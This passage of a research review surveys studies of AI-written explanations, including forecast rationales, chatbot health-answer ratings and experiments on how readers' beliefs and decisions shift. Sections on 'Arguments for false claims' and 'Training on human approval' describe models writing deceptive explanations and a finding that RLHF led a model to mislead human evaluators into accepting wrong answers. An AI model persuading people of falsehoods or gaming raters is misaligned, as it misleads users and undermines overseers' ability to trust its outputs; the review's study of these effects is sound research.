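The judges rated explanations written without any feature scores almost as highly as explanations based on SHAP scores, with averages of 4.24 and 4.28. A writer without feature scores has no direct information about how the forecasting model weighted its inputs, and can only offer sensible guesses, such as that people use more electricity for heating in winter. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the texts and not whether the texts helped anyone.

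### From high scores to five tasks

Lukassen and colleagues addressed that gap in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). They tested whether the kind of explanation that had scored well improved performance on five tasks, using 60 weeks of forecasts. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which had also written the explanations, and they made 2,730 judgements. Whenever the study compared judgements made with and without an explanation, the models saw the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP scores in both cases.

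| Task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo version | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change with a different input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
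| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: unusual inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant. But with only 60 weeks, the study could easily have missed a gain of several points, so it does not prove that the explanations had no effect.

The placebo was an explanation of a different week's forecast. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is thin, because the effect is small and the increase with the placebo was not quite statistically significant. In the first task, confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 as the judges received more information, but most of the increase, to 3.81, came before they saw an explanation.

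The last task produced the clearest result. The researchers falsified the record of earlier weeks, making electricity use too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. The forecasts became unreliable, but the explanations presented the strange figures as if they made sense. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when given no explanation and 15% when given one.

They also accepted more of the good forecasts when they had an explanation. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones hardly changed (d′ was 1.12 without explanations and 1.09 with them), but they became more willing to answer "reliable" (c went from −1.08 to −1.58). The explanations therefore acted like the convincing but uninformative rationale A. This did no harm with normal inputs, where nearly all forecasts deserved acceptance, so a company that tested only normal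 inputs would have missed the problem.

None of this shows what people would do. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled even more, since fluent writing tends to persuade them, but they might also be misled less. GPT-4o can read a table of SHAP scores, so it has little to gain from a prose version. A householder might gain much more, and might also remember something relevant, such as that the heating was on all week. In other work that Lukassen and colleagues cite, language models matched people's ratings of broad qualities fairly well but were less reliable at checking numbers.

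### Health answers and PEMAT scores

Researchers who assess chatbots' health answers often use PEMAT, the checklist for patient leaflets. *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)*, a systematic review, found 18 studies that used PEMAT's understandability scale, and most reported scores above the usual pass mark of 70%. Much of the material they assessed was videos and social media posts. Two of the studies found that chatbots' answers often contained medical jargon.

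Newer studies of chatbots mostly report good understandability, but actionability scores range from zero to nearly 90%. In *Large language models and child mortality*, four chatbots' answers about deaths among children under five had median scores of 77% for understandability and 0% for actionability. *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* also reports consistently high understandability and uniformly poor actionability.

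Other studies found much smaller gaps:

- In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, which concerned heart damage from cancer drugs, the medians for four chatbots were 91.7% and 75%.
- In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, which concerned bruised lungs, DeepSeek scored 79% and 80%, while Doubao scored 73% and 58.5%.
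- In *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, five AI systems wrote information sheets about children's illnesses. They averaged between 81% and 95% for understandability and between 74% and 89% for actionability.

The type of request may explain part of the variation. Someone who asks why young children die has not asked for advice, and an answer that lists the causes gets no points for actionability. An information sheet, by contrast, usually tells parents what to do.

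The actionability scale is also very coarse when few of its items apply. In the chemotherapy study, only four items applied. Three chatbots satisfied three of them and passed with 75%, while Meta AI satisfied two and failed with 50%. In the prostate cancer study, the two urologists who scored the chatbots marked so many actionability items as not applicable that the researchers could not calculate how well the urologists agreed.

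Most of these scores also don't account for the rest of the conversation. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* treats each of 132 answers to dental questions as a fixed text. The woman with the headache could reply "do you mean now or tomorrow?" and perhaps get the missing deadline, but only if she realises it is missing. Her follow-up would not improve the first answer's score. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* likewise cautions that PEMAT scores do not validate a chatbot as a counsellor.

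### Inspecting a rationale for missing support

Project Comprehension is a framework for inspecting AI advice in which human reviewers rate six qualities from 1 to 5. They rate the basis for a claim, which PEMAT does not assess, and whether the text signals uncertainty, seems plausible, supports understanding, is actionable and invites further questions. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues tried the framework on 240 answers to prompts such as whether an approaching object is a ship.

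Answers scored fairly well on average for plausibility and actionability, but only about 2.4 for grounding, or how clearly an answer shows its sources and assumptions. In 14.6% of cases, an answer looked good overall but showed little of what it was based on, a problem that a single overall rating would not reveal.

However, the reviewers rarely agreed. Their agreement on the six qualities ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nias and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the answers, and note that reviewers often rated different sets of answers. With so little agreement, the ratings can help identify answers to look at again but can't reliably rank them.

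### Screening before people read the advice

Tests without readers are most useful for finding faults that would affect any reader. A developer can remove the user's guess from a message and see whether the advice changes, or give the system impossible data and see whether the rationale mentions the problem. She can also give the judge each case with the rationale for a different case. If the scores stay the same, they reflect how well the rationale is written rather than whether it fits the case. A checklist can catch the missing deadline in the headache reply, and the developer doesn't need a trial to know she should add it.

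Passing a test of this kind is weaker evidence than failing one. Nobody can learn a deadline from a reply that leaves it out, but even when the reply includes it, a frightened person may overlook it, misunderstand it or decide to wait. A language model that reads every word is a poor substitute for that person. In the chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, results with simulated patients did not predict results with real people.

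## Experiments on what readers understand and believe

To find out what people take from a rationale, some researchers have participants read explanations and then answer questions or describe the subject in their own words. Others have participants rate how strongly they believe a claim before and after reading an argument for it. In some experiments participants could check what they read, while in others they had only the text and what they already knew.

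### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

An accurate explanation can still leave people with false beliefs if they read more into it than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw accurate explanations of systems that estimate a person's risk of chronic diseases such as diabetes. The explanations took four forms:

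- a bar chart of how much each measurement, such as glucose or body mass index (BMI), mattered to the system overall
- a chart of how one person's result would change if two of her measurements changed
- a counterfactual explanation in words
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree

With each explanation, participants read two statements and answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer to the other was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows that BMI affects the predicted risk but not in which direction, so it does not support the statement that a higher BMI would raise that risk.

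When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of people were right with the two-measurement chart, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. People were much worse at recognising when they didn't have enough information. They did best with the counterfactual, but even then only 39% were right, not far above the third expected from guessing. People found the two charts easier to understand but made more of these mistakes with them than with the counterfactual. Those who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing.

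People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to an unsettled statement were also more confident, on average, than people who correctly answered "cannot infer". The difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. This gap may partly reflect the answer options, since people who feel unsure are more likely to choose "cannot infer".

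The explanation stayed on the screen with the questions, so participants could have checked every answer against it. Some may have relied on general knowledge instead. A high BMI does raise the risk of diabetes, even though the chart does not show this. The loan applicant could make a similar mistake if the bank tells her that an income of £36,000 would have got her the loan. She may conclude that income matters more to the bank than debt, although the explanation does not compare the two. Xuan and colleagues recommend telling readers explicitly what an explanation does not cover.

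The false information in prose rationales is often stated outright. In one quiz question, Joshi and colleagues asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The rationale described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with 50 Cent, and most readers answered wrongly after seeing it. Atkins is the rapper Ja Rule, who has a long-running feud with 50 Cent. Readers who recognised the name could reject the rationale at once, but others would have to look Atkins up, because nothing in the text would alert them to the error.

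Joshi and colleagues also compared the language models that wrote the rationales, all now very old. On the yes/no questions, T5-Large was right more often than GPT-3 (67% against 60%), but its rationales were less useful to people. They changed the majority answer from wrong to right 15% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-3, and the majority was wrong after reading 44% of them, compared with 26% for GPT-3. Across all the models, whether a model answered a question correctly was barely related to whether its rationale helped people do so. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will write more useful rationales.

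### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI adviser can give the right advice for a wrong reason, as when the chatbot recommended calling 999 because headaches are contagious. If the wrong reason is more plausible, someone might do the right thing this time but remember the reason and misjudge the next case. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, looked for this effect among 160 Americans learning to recognise Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture.

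Participants classified six buildings by style alone, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, then another six alone. Every answer the AI gave was correct. Some participants also saw a correct explanation, while others saw a wrong one that attributed features of a different style to the building. At the end, all participants described the three styles in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

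| Help with the twelve buildings (40 people each) | Correct on the twelve | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| AI's answer and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task afterwards. In the final test, people who had read wrong explanations were right less often than people who had read correct ones (63.3% against 72.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Those who had read wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers, and better than they had done at the start. Their accuracy fell sharply once they no longer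 had the AI's answers, which had always been right, but it fell almost as much among people who had seen only those answers.

The descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They also did worse than people who had read correct explanations, by a similar margin, but that difference was not statistically significant. Wrong explanations therefore seem to have made people worse at describing the styles. If they also made people worse at recognising a building, the effect was too small for an experiment of this size to establish.

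Participants could have caught the errors by clicking a button, available while they worked on the twelve buildings, to read a correct description of each style. The photographs alone would not have revealed the errors, because the researchers had excluded any false claim that participants could spot by looking at the building. Someone who learns from a chatbot at home is in much the same position, since she could find the mistake in a reference work but would have to think of checking one.

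### Empty reasons

In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people learned more from usable explanations than from placebic ones. According to the abstract, people found both kinds equally satisfying, but the results support this for only one of the three ratings. Ratings of the AI itself were close enough to count as equal in a statistical test. The other two ratings, satisfaction with the practice session and how much the explanations had helped, could not be shown to be either different or equal. People rated usable explanations as slightly more helpful, so a larger experiment might find that they do notice the difference.

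Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people to prefer an empty explanation to none, but people who received no explanations were about as satisfied with the practice session as people who received placebic ones. The team's chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, produced the same result. So the kind of empty reason that worked at Langer's copying machine did not make people more satisfied in these experiments.

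The chess experiment suggests another way empty reasons could mislead. Participants practised puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. After a mistake, they saw the best move. A placebic explanation added that the move was the most advantageous, while a usable one might add that it forked the king and rook with a pawn. Participants scored higher for solving puzzles quickly and in few moves.

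| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Usable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People with placebic explanations did best during practice and worst in the test. The researchers suspect that the empty reasons gave them confidence without teaching them anything. However, neither kind of explanation led to test scores that differed significantly from those with no explanation. The researchers also counted only 70 people's test results, after excluding unfinished puzzles and apparent guessing.

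In both experiments, participants saw the right answers during practice, so they did not have to rely on the AI for them. The usable pension explanations also gave them a rule to check, which the placebic explanations did not. If the AI explained that people with long lifespans should claim later, participants could compare this with the lifespan and best claiming age in the next few cases.

### Longer explanations and hesitant wording

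A long explanation may seem to offer more evidence than a short one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read a language model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some read answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, to difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Others read answers by a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions.

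People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the exam answers were right. This was partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM 2. People who expected a chatbot to do better may have been right about chatbots in general.

More worryingly, people could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person would give a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59% or 60% for people and between 75% and 78% for the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the models' explanations.

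The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The shortest version had about nine words and stated only how sure the model was of its answer. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model. Like the uninformative rationale A, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version).

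The wording strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when the explanation began "I am not sure", higher when it began "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it began "I am sure". This could help if the wording matched the model's real chance of being right. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording roughly matched the model's internal probability, hesitant when it was low and confident when it was high. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. No participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its probabilities throughout, so the benefit still needs a direct test.

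Asking a model to sound unsure can also make it give bad reasons. On an exam question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer who wants to communicate doubt should base it on the model's probabilities and check that the model does not invent an explanation for it.

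Participants could do little to check these answers. The researchers told the trivia group not to look them up, and few people in the exam groups knew enough to judge them. When they chose a different answer than the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. People at home could search for trivia answers, so these results apply best to questions that people cannot or do not look up.

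### Conversational tone and a button for checking

Tone can influence belief too. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the chatbot more credible when its style was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

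Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some had to click it before continuing, while for others it was optional. The rest saw either a small warning icon or nothing. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the warning icon alone was not enough to lower it.

The optional button probably attracted people who already had doubts, so what they read after clicking may not fully explain their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry does not report separate results for it or the size of any effect. The chatbot was also wrong every time, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true information from false or just more likely to believe whatever they are told. In the second case, a friendly style would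 also help people accept good advice.

For the woman with the headache, a checking button could open the NHS page beside the chatbot's reply. But she would have to click it, and she may see little reason to after reading a reassuring reply about migraine.

### Accuracy ratings by experts and lay people

When people rate an explanation's accuracy, they may be rating its plausibility instead. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues had 20 people, nine of them experts, compare two replies to users' questions about the decisions of an AI system that assessed loan applications or diabetes risk. One reply came from a fixed template, and a language model wrote the other from the same information. Overall, people found the language model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful. Lay people also rated them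 more factually accurate than the template replies, but experts rated them less accurate.

The ratings are too inconsistent to show that fluent writing misled lay people but not experts, though they fit that explanation. Agreement on factual accuracy was close to chance, at 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among lay people, where 1 is perfect. These figures come from the three raters in each group who agreed most. Agreement on coherence was close to 0.5 in both groups, so the raters could apply a common standard to some qualities.

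Expertise should not have mattered much, because everyone could see the applicant's or patient's data, the system's decision and the original explanation. They were instructed to treat anything beyond this information as incorrect, even if it sounded right, so in principle they only had to compare two pieces of text. Their disagreement suggests that even this check is hard to do consistently, but it does not show whether they overlooked additions or disagreed about what counted as one.

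### Arguments for false claims

A language model can write an argument for almost any answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, picked the most tempting wrong answer to each and told three models to convince an audience that it was right. American online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the argument, choosing 1, 3 or 5 each time.

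| Model that wrote the argument | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large, and even that is hard to interpret because the groups' ratings differed before anyone had read an argument. The average starting ratings of the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 groups were 0.78 apart, which is more than the biggest increase. The GPT-4 group also started with the lowest ratings, so its ratings had the most room to rise. Comparing the three models therefore shows little about which one argues best.

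Another weakness of the questions was that an answer marked wrong could still make sense. When readers were asked what the government sometimes has too much of, "trouble" counted as wrong, although both "control" and "trouble" make sense. Readers needed only everyday knowledge to judge such an answer, but no source could have proved it wrong. Some readers may simply have noticed a good point in its favour.

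Ajwani and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo look for persuasive techniques in the arguments. For the everyday questions, it found that most arguments presented evidence selectively and played up the wrong answer's advantages over the others. In a separate set, the models had to argue for a wrong relationship between two sentences, and over 90% of those arguments subtly changed the question. In one pair, about two boys throwing pebbles into water, the second sentence clearly followed from the first. GPT-4 argued that it did not, because the second sentence left out details such as the boys' clothes. A reader could catch this by rereading the original question, without any outside source.

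News headlines make a better test, because they are usually true or false. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their ratings. About half of the participants rated headlines and half rated trivia. Some saw only the verdict ("This is false"), while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the explanations were deceptive, meaning they supported the wrong verdict. GPT-3 wrote several explanations for each verdict and the researchers selected among them for quality, so the experiment tested the effect of selected arguments rather than of the mistakes chatbots typically make.

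A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanation therefore increased the damage from the verdict by a little under half.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This comparison was not in their registered plan, and it may exaggerate how persuasive the deceptive explanations were. Someone who already thinks a headline is probably false can change their rating only slightly when an honest explanation confirms that view, but much more when a deceptive one contradicts it. The paper's later version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead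 People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), puts this comparison in its title.

At least one of the trivia items seems to have been mislabelled. The 2024 paper lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and gives the claim that the box is bright orange as its example of a deceptive explanation. Flight recorders are bright orange. The main results do not depend on this item, but it shows that even researchers who check their materials can easily accept a false claim when it comes with a sensible reason.

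Danry and colleagues found little sign that some readers were better protected than others against deceptive explanations. People who did well on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were not significantly less affected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic of a false headline believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its reasons are true. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, but the difference was not significant for true headlines. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was invalid because it described a nationwide bus tour with a different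 name, which would not show that the headline was true even if the tour was real.

Readers could make this check using only the text. It did not establish whether the reasons were true, and the task provided no sources for verifying them, so a valid argument based on an invented fact would pass. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but they did not test whether such teaching helps.

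### Training on human approval

Ajwani and Danry and their colleagues got persuasive arguments for wrong answers by asking models for them, but ordinary training might also teach models to produce such arguments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. If the raters overlook subtle errors, a model can earn high ratings by making wrong answers look right.

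*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test of this possibility. In 150 hours of work, human evaluators judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known right answers. After the training, the evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24% for questions about a text and by 18% for programming problems. The researchers used standard training methods and did not try to make the model deceptive.

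A person can check both kinds of answer by rereading the text or running the program on new inputs. But this takes time, and a program can work on the examples someone tries and fail on others. If this kind of training makes convincing arguments for wrong answers more common, readers should give less weight to arguments they cannot check.

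## Experiments on decisions by people without expertise

A reader can find an argument convincing and still decide against it, so researchers also run experiments that measure people's decisions. Participants see a problem and the AI's answer, then give their own answer, which the researchers score. The effect of the rationale is the difference in scores between people who see the AI's answer with a rationale and people who see only the answer. Comparing people who get a rationale with people who have no AI usually makes the rationale look more helpful, because that difference also includes the effect of seeing the AI's answer.

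### Results before 2026

Several early studies reported that people did better with an AI that explained its answers than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with pictures of meals, for example, people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with the AI, which was right 75% of the time. As with the fake hotel reviews, when the AI is more accurate than people are alone, they gain just by following it more often.

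Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two by a human expert for the LSAT questions.

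People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and the two together 89%. Adding highlighted words as an explanation resulted in 88%, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less.

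They also tried explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, the display also highlighted evidence for the other answer. People followed the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The low-confidence half of the reviews contained seven of the AI's eight errors but also 18 of its right answers, so doubting it more could easily introduce as many mistakes as it prevented.

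Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are consistent with these findings. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that adding explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions compared with showing the AI's answer alone, as Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) in *Explaining Too Much?*, found that people with AI help tend to do better than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two, people or AI, does better alone. Neither result settles whether people decide better when a language model writes fluent reasons for its answers.

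### The effect of an answer alone

Even a short wrong answer from an AI can do a lot of harm. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The six questions were about small visual details in films that people rarely describe in writing, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers told the model to answer briefly. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

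One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of its participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

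In a different experiment, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 44% to 3% when they could ask for advice. It also fell when the advice appeared automatically, from 35% to 1%, so the drop did not depend on people choosing to ask.

Across all the experiments, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI's advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right. Having money at stake made people ask for advice a little less often and raised their accuracy, but they still did badly. At the rates in the table, people without the AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and people with it about 38 cents.

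Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be called sensible delegation because the advice was so bad, but participants had no way to know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. With equal rewards and penalties, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right seems higher than 50%, and people who had the AI were far more confident than that. Their mistake was to believe that the AI's answers were correct. The same behaviour would have served them well with an AI that was usually right.

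These experiments did not compare short answers with reasoned ones, so they cannot show what reasons add. They do show how much an answer given with little or no support can influence people's decisions. Danry and colleagues' results with news headlines are consistent with this, since the AI's wrong verdict changed beliefs more than the accompanying deceptive explanation. The confident words "this is a migraine" might be enough to stop the woman with the headache from ringing 111, whatever reasons followed.

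### Neutral and persuasive reasons

Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person, for example that a student was 17, studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class, wanted to go to university and had missed school twice. They also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about two thirds of the time for students and about three quarters of the time for incomes. After each decision, participants found out whether they had been right.

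A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, but the extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). Reliance increased most clearly with the neutral explanations. It was lower with the extremely persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

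If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it five points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only two points. An experiment with 80 people per style could easily miss a gain that small. But when Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at noticing when not to follow it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

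About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% did so with neutral explanations. The shares were 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles. The difference is not statistically significant, but nothing in the results suggests that making explanations more persuasive would help people.

### Problems that people cannot check

Participants in that experiment could compare the AI's prediction with their own experience of school or work, but people given Palod and colleagues' exam problems had little except the explanation to judge by. Palod and colleagues used five groups of 25 participants. Each participant judged eight of the AI's answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

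| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against (dual explanation) | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

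The d′ values, which measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, can be calculated from the two acceptance rates. Other figures in the paper give acceptance rates for wrong answers that differ from those used here by little more than a percentage point.

In these numbers, false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts, was highest in the group that saw only the answer. Yet Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

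They also describe traces as persuasive but not informative, because people accepted more answers "regardless of their correctness", but people with traces accepted far more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, and it raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points. Traces did make people more willing to accept answers in general (c fell from −0.18 to −0.39), but people with traces were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

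The evidence for reduced overreliance is strongest for dual explanations. People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they still accepted more right answers than people who had no explanation. Palod and colleagues compare dual explanations to peer review, in which a referee lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. They write that only dual explanations improved both acceptance rates, but the table shows that summaries also improved both, by a smaller amount.

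The advantage of dual explanations is also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points between two groups can easily arise by chance. The increase of nearly 15 points in right answers accepted by people shown a trace is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from only 25 people.

Even if the rates are accurate, the better choice depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with traces, dual explanations led people to reject about seven more of every 100 wrong answers, but also about seven more of every 100 right ones. If the AI is wrong half the time, these effects cancel out and overall accuracy is the same, so dual explanations are preferable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the rates stayed the same, people would reject about nine extra right answers for each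 extra wrong one.

Before seeing each answer, participants also rated whether they could solve the problem themselves. When they said they could not, they judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51% with the one-sided argument and between 57% and 59% with the other three kinds of explanation. When they said they knew the solution, they did best with no explanation (80%) and worst with a dual explanation (62%). There were few such cases, but the result makes sense because someone who already knows the answer gains nothing from an argument against it.

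Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for dual explanations and 57% for traces. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the one-sided argument, even though participants accepted the most wrong answers with it.

### Traces and summaries in a chat

Fernandes and colleagues tested traces and summaries with many more people. They had 559 American adults solve ten LSAT-style logic problems shown beside an AI chat window. Participants had to message the AI at least once about each problem, and could send as many messages as they liked. The AI was right on five of the ten problems.

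One group received only GPT-5's answers, and another also received a summary of its reasoning. GPT-5's full reasoning traces are hidden, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, for the group that saw full traces. This group read the trace first and had to press a button to see the final answer.

| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
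| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The most informative comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because the same model produced both the answers and the summaries. Summaries raised trust but not scores. With almost 190 people in each group, the results make a benefit of more than about a quarter of a problem unlikely. The summary group spent 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, though part of that time was spent on extra questions about the reasoning.

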